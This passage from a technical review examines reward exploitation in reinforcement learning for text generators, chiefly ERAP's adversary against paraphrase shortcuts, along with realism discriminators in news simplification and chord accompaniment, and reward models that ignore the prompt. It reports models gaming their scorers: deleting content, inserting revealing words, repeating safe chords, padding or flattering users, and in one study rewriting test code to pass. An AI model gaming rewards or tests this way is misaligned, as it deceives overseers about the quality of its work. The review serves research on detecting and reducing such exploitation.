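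Leakage also affects newer evaluations that use large language models as observers. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced class names with neutral labels such as "Class_1", so that the observer would have to rely on the explanations. A fake explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for then scored highest. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a fake in every test of this kind, to show how much of a score leakage alone could produce.

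Hase and colleagues also score single explanations: 1 if adding the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if the prediction stays right or stays wrong. Only the equal weighting of leaking and non-leaking explanations requires a whole collection. When they went on to train explanation generators, two years before ERAP, they too subtracted a penalty:

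reward = α · p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) · p(answer | explanation)

Hase and colleagues' reward is nearly the same as ERAP's consistency score minus its penalty. However, they get both probabilities from a single simulator that keeps learning, whereas ERAP uses a fixed oracle and a separate adversary. Hase and colleagues also have no rule for waiving the penalty.

They tried this objective on two kinds of generator, one that writes its explanation from the question alone and one that also sees the answer it has to explain. For each, they compared REINFORCE with a method that approximates a gradient through the words. The table gives LAS in percentage points.

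| Generator and dataset | Ordinary training | Penalty, approximate gradient | Penalty, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| Question and answer, SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| Question only, common sense | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| Question and answer, common sense | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

With the approximate gradient, leakage fell from 85.58% to 75.21% for the generator in the last row, but only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. REINFORCE, the algorithm that ERAP uses, was unstable in training and lowered LAS for both generators that saw the answer. Hase and colleagues advise interpreting those results cautiously.

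## How strong is the evidence that the adversary works?

Sancheti and colleagues conclude that the adversary reduces the shortcuts their generator learns. Their direct evidence is one comparison of automatic scores with and without the adversary, and three pairs of printed outputs. All their other measurements are of the full system. The table gives the scores on the SICK test set.

| System | BLEU | Diversity | Consistency |
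|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 17.20 | 74.25 | 65.53 |
| Three scorers, no adversary | 21.68 | 68.41 | 93.60 |
| Three scorers and adversary (full ERAP) | 28.20 | 59.35 | 68.61 |
| Human paraphrases | – | 48.58 | 81.55 |
| Source copied unchanged | 51.42 | 0.00 | 45.98 |

With the adversary, the oracle accepted about 750 fewer of the 3,014 outputs. Consistency was 13 points lower than for the human paraphrases and only 3 points higher than for the generator before reinforcement learning. Sancheti and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the 3-point gain might not recur if the generator were trained again.

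### Two figures for diversity

The paper gives the full system's diversity as 59.35 in its comparison of ERAP with other systems, but as 40.65 in its comparison of scorer combinations. The published conference version still contains both figures. They add up to 100, which suggests that one is the diversity and the other is the overlap with the source.

The paper's main quality measure, iBLEU, shows which is which. It rewards overlap with the human paraphrase and subtracts something for overlap with the source. A copied source overlaps with itself completely, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reproduce its reported iBLEU of 21.14:

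0.8 · 51.42 − 0.2 · 100 = 21.14

For the full system, the reported iBLEU is 14.43, and the same weights give

0.8 · 28.20 − 0.2 · 40.65 = 14.43

An overlap of 59.35 would give 10.69 instead, so 40.65 is the overlap and 59.35 is the diversity. Sancheti and colleagues' conference poster also lists a diversity of 59.35. The adversary lowered diversity by 9 points but left it above the human level. The mix-up matters because a diversity of 40.65 would mean that ERAP copies more than people do.

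The formula also gives some evidence about deletion. For the version without the adversary, it gives 11.03, slightly less than the reported 11.29, probably because iBLEU uses standard BLEU, which penalizes short texts, while the diversity score omits that penalty. If so, the gap implies that the outputs without the adversary were about 4% shorter than their sources overall. The full system shows no gap, so its outputs were at least as long as their sources.

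This is indirect evidence that the adversary reduced deletion. But 4% is a small difference. Cuts as drastic as *a shirtless man escorts a horse* can't have been the norm across all requests, although longer outputs for reverse entailment may hide some of them. The extra length could also be padding that a generator adds to its forward entailments to mislead the adversary.

### Where did the consistency go?

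If the oracle had accepted those outputs only because of shortcuts, a successful adversary would be expected to lower consistency sharply. But removing a shortcut need not lower consistency, because the generator could replace it with a genuine paraphrase that has the same relation. If it had always done so, the score might have settled near the 81.55% of the human paraphrases. In net terms, for about a quarter of the requests, the generator lost an output that the oracle accepted and found no acceptable substitute.

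The adversary may also have penalized outputs that correctly followed the request, since these carry cues to the requested relation too. Hase and colleagues found a related overlap between good and revealing text in explanations. On SNLI, crowd workers rated explanations slightly higher when a model could predict the answer from them (3.21 against 3.02 out of 5).

A score so close to the pre-trained generator's weakly suggests that the penalty cancelled the consistency reward altogether, but another result is evidence against this. Sancheti and colleagues also applied the full procedure, including the adversary, to a generator pre-trained without relation labels, and it scored 66.89%. A generator that ignored the requests and always wrote equivalent paraphrases would score about 46%, the share of test requests that ask for equivalence. The reward must therefore still have taught the generator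 to follow requests, though it may have done so early in training, before the adversary became effective.

A partial loss of honest compliance remains quite possible. Even if the full system satisfied every request for equivalence, the oracle must have accepted at least 42% of its answers to the other requests. The same calculation gives at least 36% for the pre-trained generator and at least 88% for the version without the adversary. Sancheti and colleagues don't break the scores down by relation, so it's unclear whether any loss fell mainly on forward or reverse entailment.

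The rise in BLEU from 21.68 to 28.20 doesn't settle whether the adversary works. Overlap with the source also rose, from 31.59 to 40.65, and in both versions BLEU is about 0.69 times that overlap. The ratio is the same for the version rewarded only for consistency and similarity, which copied heavily. The gain in BLEU is therefore about what we would expect from more copying alone. BLEU can rise by more than copying would explain, as it did for a generator trained directly on SICK's human paraphrases, which reached 45.21 with an overlap of only 48.40.

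### The printed outputs

The pairs of outputs are more encouraging than the scores.

| Source and request | Without the adversary | With the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| a shirtless man "escorting a horse that is pulling a carriage along a road" (forward) | a shirtless man escorts a horse | a shirtless person is escorting a horse who is dragging a carriage |
| a man and a woman are walking through a wooded area (reverse) | a desert man and a woman walk through a wooded area | a man and a woman are walking down a path through a wooded area |
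| four girls are doing backbends and playing outdoors (reverse) | four girls do backbends and play outside with mexico | four girls do backbends and play games outside |

In the first row, the full system generalizes "man" to "person" and omits the road, which is about as much detail as a forward entailment needs to lose. The adversary may have discouraged the earlier version only because it was so short.

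The additions in the other two rows make sense, but the path is invented. Invented details are unavoidable with reverse entailment, and in stories, the use that Sancheti and colleagues suggest for it, a plausible detail is good enough. In a news report, "down a path" would be just as unfounded as "desert" and harder to spot. The adversary doesn't take into account whether there was a path. It probably favors the phrase because paths turn up in sentences of every kind, so the word reveals little about the request.

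Three pairs that the researchers picked themselves can illustrate a change but can't measure it. They could have got a rough count by searching the outputs of both versions for "desert", "and says" and "with mexico".

### The human ratings

People rated 25 outputs from each of eight systems. Three crowd workers scored each output from 1 to 5 for similarity to the source, diversity of expression and grammar. The crowd workers couldn't pass the qualification test for judging relations, so Sancheti and colleagues judged the relations themselves, without knowing which system had produced each output. The table compares their judgments with the oracle's for the five systems most relevant here.

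| System | Correct relation, oracle | Correct relation, human | Similarity | Diversity | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained with relation labels | 65.53% | 48% | 4.67 | 2.60 | 4.67 |
| Full ERAP | 68.61% | 64% | 3.95 | 2.68 | 4.42 |
| Full ERAP, pre-trained without labels | 66.89% | 40% | 3.98 | 2.85 | 4.10 |
| Supervised on human paraphrases | 70.24% | 48% | 3.80 | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| Best of 20 samples | 66.85% | 28% | 3.05 | 2.89 | 4.27 |

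ERAP scored highest, with 16 of 25 outputs correct (64%), against 12 each for the pre-trained and supervised generators. With so few outputs, ERAP's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 80%. Comparing ERAP with either generator, Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of outputs as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.39, so two equally good systems would often differ by this much.

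The systems seem to have answered the same 25 requests, so they can be compared request by request. Even in the best case for ERAP, where it got four requests right that the other system got wrong and never the reverse, the p-value would be 0.125. Eleven of the 25 requests were for equivalence, so copying every source would have scored 44%, one item fewer than the pre-trained and supervised generators.

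The biggest gap in the evidence is that the human ratings don't measure what the adversary contributed, because the version without the adversary wasn't among the eight systems rated.

Rating the version without the adversary only on its relations might not have helped much either, because a careful human judge would have to agree with the oracle that *a shirtless man escorts a horse* is a forward entailment. That version might well have scored higher on this measure than the one with the adversary. The ratings for similarity and for grammar, which also covered comprehensibility, would have been more likely to show the damage.

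The human diversity ratings cast doubt on the automatic measure. The pre-trained generator has by far the highest automatic diversity in the table, 74.25, but the lowest human diversity rating, 2.60. Readers may therefore hardly notice the 9-point drop in automatic diversity that the adversary caused.

### Picking the best of 20 outputs

The last row of the table comes from re-ranking, an alternative to reinforcement learning. Sancheti and colleagues took a generator that received no relation request and was trained on SICK's human paraphrases, sampled several outputs for each source, and kept the one with the highest combined score for the relation they wanted. The oracle accepted 40.15% of the outputs with one sample per source, 56.67% with 5, 62.67% with 10 and 66.85% with 20.

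Re-ranking looks better than ERAP on the automatic measures but did poorly with the human judges. Its consistency is within two points of ERAP's, and its BLEU is 41.44 against ERAP's 28.20, although it depends on human paraphrases and has to write 20 outputs to deliver one. The judges found the requested relation in only 7 of its 25 outputs, too far below the oracle's 66.85% to be chance. Picking the highest-scoring of 20 candidates apparently favors outputs that the oracle misjudges, so selection can exploit a scorer's errors without any training against it. The paper's formula for the combined score includes the adversary's penalty, but if the researchers applied it here, it didn't stop selection from favoring misjudged outputs.

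ERAP does better on this count. The human judges accepted 64% of its outputs and the oracle accepted 68.61%, so the oracle doesn't seem to overrate it by much. The adversary may contribute to this agreement, but it evidently doesn't guarantee it. The generator pre-trained without labels was trained against the same kind of adversary, and the human judges accepted 40% of its outputs while the oracle accepted 66.89%. With 25 outputs, the close match for full ERAP may also be partly luck.

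### ParaNMT and data augmentation

Sancheti and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a generator pre-trained on ParaNMT, another large paraphrase collection made by machine translation. ERAP's training raised consistency from 66.52% to 73.95%, a gain of more than 7 points, compared with 3 in the first experiment. It also raised BLEU from 20.57 to 28.10, but diversity fell from 67.89 to 54.21. This time ERAP had the highest consistency of all the systems, ahead of re-ranking at 69.81% and the supervised generator at 65.53%.

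So the benefit of the whole procedure doesn't depend on ParaBank. But there is again no version without the adversary, and the first experiment suggests that such a version would have scored even higher with the oracle.

Finally, Sancheti and colleagues tested whether the paraphrases are useful as training data. They paraphrased the premises and hypotheses in SICK's training set, added the new pairs to the original ones, and trained RoBERTa classifiers to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis. They labeled each new pair by rule. For example, if a premise entails a hypothesis, it should also entail an equivalent paraphrase of that hypothesis. They assumed that uncontrolled paraphrases were equivalent to the originals.

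To measure the harm done by wrong labels, they also paraphrased the test set, checked 1,253 of the resulting pairs by hand, and found 218 that the rules had mislabeled. A classifier that has learned errors from mislabeled training pairs should do poorly on these 218 pairs.

| Paraphrases added to the training data | Ordinary test pairs | The 218 mislabeled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.78% | 83.02% |
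| Uncontrolled | 93.68% | 69.72% |
| Supervised generator, equivalent | 94.62% | 77.98% |
| Supervised generator, equivalent and reverse | 93.95% | 75.69% |
| ERAP, equivalent | 94.58% | 78.44% |
| ERAP, equivalent and reverse | 93.86% | 69.72% |

ERAP's equivalent paraphrases improved ordinary accuracy by 0.8 points and did much less harm on the difficult pairs than uncontrolled paraphrases did. The supervised generator did about as well, with one fewer correct answer among the 218. Training without paraphrases was still safest for the difficult pairs.

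Adding ERAP's reverse-entailing paraphrases lowered accuracy on the 218 pairs from 78.44% to 69.72%, a loss of 19 pairs, which is exactly the accuracy reached with the uncontrolled paraphrases. The labeling rule may be partly to blame. It always keeps the original label when the premise becomes more specific, which is only sound when the original premise entails the hypothesis. For example, "A man and a woman are walking through a wooded area" doesn't entail that they are on a path. After ERAP adds "down a path", the premise does entail it, but the rule still labels the pair as not entailed.

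The supervised generator's paraphrases went through the same rule, though, and led to the loss of only five pairs. ERAP's additions did worse, perhaps because they were less often true reverse entailments or because they more often supplied the detail that a hypothesis was about. This is the least flattering result in the paper, since the adversary was supposed to prevent the insertion shortcut. The adversary may still have helped, because paraphrases from the version without it might have done more damage.

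### Later uses

No later work appears to have replicated ERAP's adversary or trained a hypothesis-only adversary against another text generator. The most similar recent methods subtract what a model can predict when given only partial information, but they don't train that model on the generator's outputs to detect shortcuts.

*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that writes practice questions for training AI agents to answer questions by searching. A good question should require facts from several passages. An earlier system, Dr. Zero, rewarded difficult questions. Qian and colleagues found that its generator had written more than 80% of the supposedly multi-step questions without searching, and that the passage it started from usually contained the answer already.

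Their own reward compares how probable a language model finds the correct answer A in different conditions:

gain = log p(A | question, all passages) − max over shortcuts b of log p(A | question, b)

The logarithms are averages per token. The shortcuts include the question with no passage, with the starting passage, with the results of a single search, and with each passage alone. The generator is rewarded only if the full set of passages scores higher than every shortcut. ERAP's penalty is based on one kind of partial input, the output by itself, while this penalty uses the most revealing of several. The scoring model stays fixed within each round, and the next round uses the latest version of the question-answering agent as the scoring model.

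Agents trained this way were 1.7 to 9.5 percentage points more accurate on multi-step questions than agents trained with Dr. Zero, depending on the underlying model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Qian and colleagues also gave their generator ready-made chains of related facts to write about. The result supports the general idea of subtracting what partial information reveals, but it provides little evidence about training an adversary to find new shortcuts.

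Zhou and colleagues also rely on a fixed judge to penalize leaked answers, but they tested their question rewriter on language models not used in its training. The average accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on seven benchmarks rose from 54.06% to 57.40%. The equivalent for ERAP would be to grade its outputs with an NLI classifier other than its oracle.

### The missing experiment

A proper test would run ERAP with and without the adversary on all three requests for every source, so that the topic of a sentence couldn't reveal the request. The next step would be to train new hypothesis-only classifiers to predict the request from the outputs. They have to be new because another classifier may still detect a cue that one adversary fails to detect, as Stacey and colleagues found with sentence vectors.

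*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) offers a ready-made procedure for text written by language models. It trains a simple classifier on single words and another based on BERT, a pre-trained language model that can also use word order and context. The first would catch "desert", and the second might catch odd phrasing in general. Running both on human paraphrases too would show how much they can infer from honest answers alone. An adversary that worked as intended would reduce what they can infer from the generator's outputs to roughly that level. If they could infer less than that, the generator would probably be disguising correct paraphrases.

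Human judges would rate outputs from both versions, without knowing which version produced each, for the relation and for whether the added or missing details leave a sensible paraphrase. Detecting a difference like 64% against 48% four times out of five would take about 150 outputs from each version, far more than 25.

ERAP should also be compared with simpler remedies. The adversary weakens the incentive to satisfy the oracle, and a weaker incentive alone might reduce shortcuts. One could train without the adversary and stop as soon as consistency reaches 68.61%, or lower the weight of the consistency score until consistency ends up at that level. If those outputs were as good as ERAP's, the adversary would add computation without improving the outputs.

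## Can a discriminator that judges only realism do the same job?

ERAP's adversary can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut tends to appear with one of the three relations. A realism discriminator also receives only the output, but it estimates whether the text came from real data or from the generator. It needs no labels, only real texts to compare with the generated ones. Pang and colleagues suggested adding such a discriminator to counter reward exploitation, and other researchers had already tried it.

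### Simplifying the news

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, trained the language model GPT-2 to rewrite news paragraphs in simpler English. They had too few simplified articles to train on, so they used reinforcement learning with three scores between 0 and 1:

- Simplicity depends on how far the reading grade falls and on whether the new words are more common than the ones they replace, as when "strong" replaces "vigorous".
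- Fluency combines the probability that a fixed language model gives the output with the verdict of a realism discriminator.
- Salience hides about 40% of the source's words, everything except function words, and measures how many of them another model can restore after reading the output.

Two hand-written checks can set the whole reward to zero. One rejects outputs less than 0.6 times or more than 1.5 times the length of the source. The other rejects outputs containing any name that isn't in the source, because new names in generated text are usually errors. This means it also rejects harmless changes, such as writing "Bolivia" for "La Paz".

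ERAP adds its scores, but Laban and colleagues multiply theirs, so one very low score makes the whole product low. Multiplying would have helped ERAP with some shortcuts but not others. In the invented scores used earlier for ERAP's three scorers, a near-copy with 1, 0.97 and 0.05 narrowly beat a real rewording with 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 in the weighted sum. When the scores are multiplied, the rewording wins by 0.39 to 0.05. But a drastic deletion with 0.98, 0.50 and 0.70 still beats a faithful paraphrase with 0.70, 0.70 and 0.45, by 0.34 to 0.22, because none of the deletion's scores is near zero.

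Laban and colleagues added the discriminator because the language model in the fluency score never changes, so the generator can learn to exploit its flaws, for example by altering capital letters. After every 2,000 new samples, they reset the discriminator to the original RoBERTa and train it again to tell the generator's paragraphs from the original news paragraphs. Because the original paragraphs are unsimplified, the discriminator may penalize a genuine simplification for being simpler, which the simplicity score rewards.

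### What happened without each score

Laban and colleagues also trained three versions, each with one score missing. In the table, coverage is the share of hidden words that the other model could restore, and the last column uses Lexile, a readability measure that wasn't part of the reward.

| Score removed | Length relative to source | Coverage | Outputs easier to read than the source |
|---|---|---|---|
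| None | 0.85 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Fluency | 1.02 | 0.90 | 95% |
| Salience | 1.01 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Simplicity | 0.92 | 0.81 | 23% |

Without the fluency score, the generator wrote fragments. Its version of a story about NASA's Curiosity rover includes "The of.. To mark. The space agency has." These fragments scored better than the full system's output on nearly every automatic measure, because short phrases count as simple and still contain most of the source's words. Without the simplicity score, the rewritten story was harder to read than the original.

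Without the salience score, the story no longer named Mars or mentioned that the rover had spent 3,000 days there. The fluency score, which includes the discriminator, was still in place but didn't prevent these omissions. This is only one example, and the table doesn't support the general claim that the salience score preserves content, because the full system has the lowest coverage of the four. These experiments also don't isolate the discriminator, since removing the fluency score also removed the language model.

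Laban and colleagues gave crowd workers short news texts with five questions each and timed how long they took to answer all five correctly. Readers of the system's texts took 142.6 seconds on average, 18% less than the 174.0 seconds for the originals. But the system's texts were 13% shorter. If reading time is proportional to length, the shortening would account for about 23 of the 31 seconds saved, leaving a speed-up of 6%. After the same correction, professional simplifications had a speed-up of 15%. The correction may be too large, because time and length were only weakly correlated (0.09).

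### A chord generator that repeated itself

The clearest test of a discriminator that receives only the output comes from music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a melody with chords in real time. The model has to choose each chord using only the melody and chords played so far.

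The model learned first by imitating existing songs, then by reinforcement learning. Its main reward, called coherence, came from neural networks that estimate how well a complete chord sequence fits the melody. The model learned to keep repeating a few safe chords that fit almost any melody. A musician who played with an earlier system trained on this kind of reward complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

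Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that receives the chords y without the melody x and returns D(y), the estimated probability that they came from a real song. The full reward is

R(x, y) = coherence(x, y) + rules(x, y) − log(1 − D(y))

where the rules subtract points for malformed output, long silences, stopping early and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The last term is the adversarial reward. It is 0.11 when D(y) is 0.1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 2.30 when it is 0.9.

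Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, work out what several rewards of this type amount to if the discriminator is ideal. Let p(y) be how often an output occurs in real data and q(y) how often the generator produces it. The ideal discriminator returns p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)), so the adversarial reward becomes

−log(1 − D(y)) = log(1 + p(y) / q(y))

An output that the generator produces as often as real musicians do receives a reward of log 2, or 0.69. If the generator produces it ten times as often, the reward falls to 0.10. The generator can therefore use a simple chord progression without losing reward, as long as it doesn't overuse it.

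A discriminator that learns too fast would give every output a score near zero, and the generator couldn't tell which changes were improvements. Wu and colleagues therefore train it in two phases:

1. During the first 200 updates of the generator, they update the discriminator after every fifth one.
2. After that, they update it only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three generator updates, exceeds 1.0. A typical output then has a D(y) of about 0.63, so the generator has begun to pass for real.

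Over 1,000 generator updates, the discriminator had only 67, and 27 of those came in the second phase.

The table gives the results on test melodies and on Wikifonia, a song collection that Wu and colleagues kept out of the training data. Harmony is the share of time when the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of outputs contains.

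| System | Harmony, test | Diversity, test | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The second and third rows differ only in the adversarial reward, a comparison that ERAP's human ratings lack. The discriminator restored most of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed, without reducing harmony. Wu and colleagues repeated the training three times. Diversity on the test melodies averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a much larger gap than the variation between runs. The gain in harmony, from 0.477 to 0.497, is less certain because the runs with the discriminator varied by about as much. With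 a different reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

Hiding the melody from the discriminator helped. When Wu and colleagues gave it both melody and chords, diversity fell to 23.5 and harmony to 0.467. They suspect that the discriminator memorized particular melody-chord pairs from the training songs.

However, the discriminator couldn't replace the hand-written rules. Without them, the generator produced sequences that weren't valid chords. This is surprising, because malformed output should be easy to tell from real songs. It probably happened because the reward is a sum, so a high coherence score can make up for a low adversarial one. Doubling the adversarial reward's weight didn't help. Harmony fell to 0.456 and diversity stayed about the same.

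In a blind test, twelve experienced musicians then played with the imitation-only model, the full system and ReaLchords, an earlier system trained on coherence. They rated the full system highest for matching their melody, adapting quickly and giving them a sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. ReaLchords also had less varied training data and no bonus for unpredictable choices, so the ratings don't show how much of the lead came from the discriminator.

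All of this concerns chords, so applying it to text is an inference. A discriminator that receives only the output is well suited to catching repetition, but many of a paraphrase's faults lie in its relation to the source.

### Realism discriminators for text and code

Two studies tested realism discriminators on language models, but both let the discriminator also see the prompt. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, with a discriminator that compared their answers with GPT-5-Chat's. When they trained the discriminator in advance and froze it, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps when they kept training the discriminator, which supports Laban and colleagues' decision to keep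 retraining theirs.

Damani and colleagues tested cheating directly with a model that had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution with an unchanged file of test code. The reward came from running the returned test code, so the model could also earn it by rewriting the test. With ordinary reinforcement learning after supervised training, it cheated more than 96% of the time, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. With the discriminator, it cheated 1% of the time, and the share of problems it really solved rose from 20% to 60%. The discriminator learned from another model's solutions, 10% of which were cheats.

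Here the reward is the test score (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) multiplied by the discriminator's probability, so a cheat that the discriminator detects gets almost no reward. When Damani and colleagues added the two numbers instead, a detected cheat still got the point for passing the test, and the results on this task were much worse.

Cheating increased around the 30th training step and then disappeared, presumably because the discriminator had to see the trick before it could learn to detect it. ERAP's adversary has the same delay. To stop old tricks from coming back, Damani and colleagues take half of the discriminator's generated examples from recent outputs and half from a random sample of all earlier ones. Laban and colleagues train their discriminator from scratch every time and keep no such sample of earlier outputs.

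Other results from the same paper show the limits of judging only realism. In a task where the model had to repair faulty programs, training on the discriminator's score alone produced small, human-looking edits but no more working programs than before. In story writing, a discriminator that read the full stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generated stories swung up and down during training. Damani and colleagues got steadier results by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

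*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result for images similar to ERAP's with several scorers. It finds that combining rewards only partly prevents exploitation, and that adding a reward model trained to penalize visible flaws in the images reduces it.

### The two adversaries on ERAP's shortcuts

Nobody appears to have tried both kinds of adversary on the same generator, so this comparison is based on reasoning rather than experiments. Suppose ERAP had a realism discriminator trained on the human-written captions in SICK.

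| Output | Label-predicting adversary | Realism discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| *a shirtless man escorts a horse*, with the carriage and road left out | May detect it, since short outputs suggest forward entailment | Should miss it, since it is a normal caption |
| *a desert man and a woman* | Should detect it if "desert" mostly serves one relation | Should detect it if "desert" is rarer in real captions |
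| *play outside with mexico* | Should detect it | Should detect it |
| Equally odd wording for all three relations | Should miss it | Should detect it |
| An honest paraphrase with wording typical of its relation | May penalize it | Should accept it |
| An almost exact copy of the source | Should miss it in most cases | Should miss it, since the source is a real caption |

The realism discriminator's main weakness is that it can miss deletions. A fluent sentence that omits half the source looks as real as any other short sentence. If the generator wrote short sentences much more often than people do, the discriminator could learn to use length as a cue, as it did with the stories. But it would then penalize all short outputs, including good paraphrases of short sources. The generator would only have to match the usual mix of lengths, which it could do while still dropping the carriage from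 one sentence and padding another.

A realism discriminator should easily catch "with mexico" because it's odd English, and a hypothesis-only adversary should catch it because the generator used it for reverse entailment. But a realism discriminator may let such phrases through. One text in Laban and colleagues' reader study said that of 70 planned summer camps, "54 were held mostly", where the original said "virtually". Training with the discriminator had evidently not stopped the generator from making this kind of error.

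The realism discriminator has one clear advantage over Sancheti and colleagues' adversary, which may penalize a general word in a forward entailment or an added detail in a reverse entailment. Because the realism discriminator doesn't predict the relation, its training shouldn't lead it to penalize either one, as long as people write such sentences too. But it would favor the style of its real examples, which in SICK are plain descriptions of photographs and videos.

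Neither adversary can detect missing content directly, because neither receives the source. Recent simplification systems check for it with other parts of the reward. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) run an NLI classifier in both directions on matching passages and give full marks only if each entails the other. A larger language model, rather than a discriminator, grades how natural the text is. After training, the English outputs kept more of the meaning (80.8 against 75.3 out of 100) but read slightly less naturally (82.9 against 86.9). ERAP couldn't require entailment in both directions, because two of its three relations rule it out.

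Researchers also still use hand-written checks. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, found that their main scorer often gave higher scores when the model failed to stop writing, because the extra text happened to contain more words from the reference. They added a penalty for outputs more than five words longer than the reference. During training, the share of outputs penalized fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%.

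A length check would have caught the deletion in ERAP's printed example. Laban and colleagues' minimum length ratio of 0.6 would require at least nine words for the 15-word source. It would have rejected all three outputs from the versions without the adversary and accepted the full system's 12-word output. The limit would need adjusting for forward entailment, where a valid paraphrase may be short. A generator could also meet the limit by padding a shortened sentence to nine words, though a realism discriminator might detect the padding if it made the sentence sound unnatural.

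## How are shortcuts that ignore the prompt handled in large language models?

Developers of large language models often use a single reward model instead of several scorers like ERAP's. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response together and returns a number. It learns from human comparisons: a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises that response's score relative to the other's. The usual formula for the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ on prompt x is

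P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where r is the reward and σ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

A reward model receives the prompt but may make little use of it. If people usually chose the longer or more agreeable response in its training data, the model can learn to favor length or agreement whatever the prompt. A language model trained with this reward model can then score higher by padding its answers or flattering the user. The reward model's shortcut resembles one in natural language inference (NLI), where a classifier can predict some labels from the hypothesis alone. In this comparison, the prompt corresponds to the premise and the response to the hypothesis.

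Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why ordinary training allows reward models to ignore the prompt. Most pairs of responses appear in the data with only one prompt, so widening the gap between their rewards reduces the training loss whether or not the gap depends on the prompt. When they replaced the prompts given to a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, with others from its training data, the gaps stayed centered on their original values.

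The test resembles Elazar and colleagues' random premises, but its result is harder to interpret. A clear response may deserve a higher score than a garbled one under any prompt, so some of the score gap between two responses should remain even when neither answers the question, though much of it should disappear.

### Separating the prompt-free part of the reward

Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two responses into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part, which stays the same for every prompt. They define the prompt-free gap d as the number that satisfies

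average over prompts x of σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − d ) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the two responses. Once d is subtracted, neither response is preferred overall, and any remaining preference depends on the prompt. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a simple search finds the right value of d without training another model.

Suppose the gap is 6 for one prompt and 0 for two others, all equally likely. The plain average is 2, but d is about 1.08. Subtracting d leaves gaps of 4.92, −1.08 and −1.08, which correspond to probabilities of about 99%, 25% and 25%. These probabilities average 50%.

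The method has much in common with ERAP's subtraction, but uses the result differently:

| | ERAP | Reward decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | The oracle's probability for the requested relation, given source and output | The reward gap between two responses to a prompt |
| Part that ignores the source or prompt | The adversary's probability for that relation, given the output alone | The gap d |
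| How it is obtained | A second classifier learns it from the generator's outputs | A search using the same reward model and other prompts |
| Use | Subtracted from the generator's reward | Selects training pairs for the reward model |

An ideal version of ERAP's adversary would return a plain average of the oracle's probabilities over possible sources. Mao and colleagues reject a plain average of rewards because rewards under different prompts may be on different scales. In their example, one response gets a reward of 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the other gets 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, but the second gets the higher reward on 99.9% of prompts. ERAP avoids this problem because its oracle returns probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.

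Both methods can remove too much. For most datasets, Mao and colleagues can't calculate which prompts might have produced a response, so they give the real prompt a fixed weight and split the remaining weight among randomly chosen prompts. If the real prompt had all the weight, d would equal the whole gap and nothing would count as prompt-related. An adversary that is too strong causes the same problem in ERAP.

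Mao and colleagues train the reward model mainly on pairs where the preferred response has a small or negative prompt-free advantage, and return the other pairs to the dataset for a limited number of later attempts. A large prompt-free advantage means the reward model already scores the right response higher for reasons unrelated to the prompt, so more training on that pair could strengthen the bias. They don't use the prompt-related part as a reward because a reward model may not divide neatly into a sum of two parts.

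One test of this method used data in which people had preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs improved from 72% to 82%. RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial comparisons to the training data, reached 77%. These are averages over three training runs.

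### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, also start from the response alone, but try to predict the prompt from it. The idea is that a response that addresses the prompt should contain enough information to reconstruct what the prompt asked for. Padding and flattery should add little, since they could accompany any prompt.

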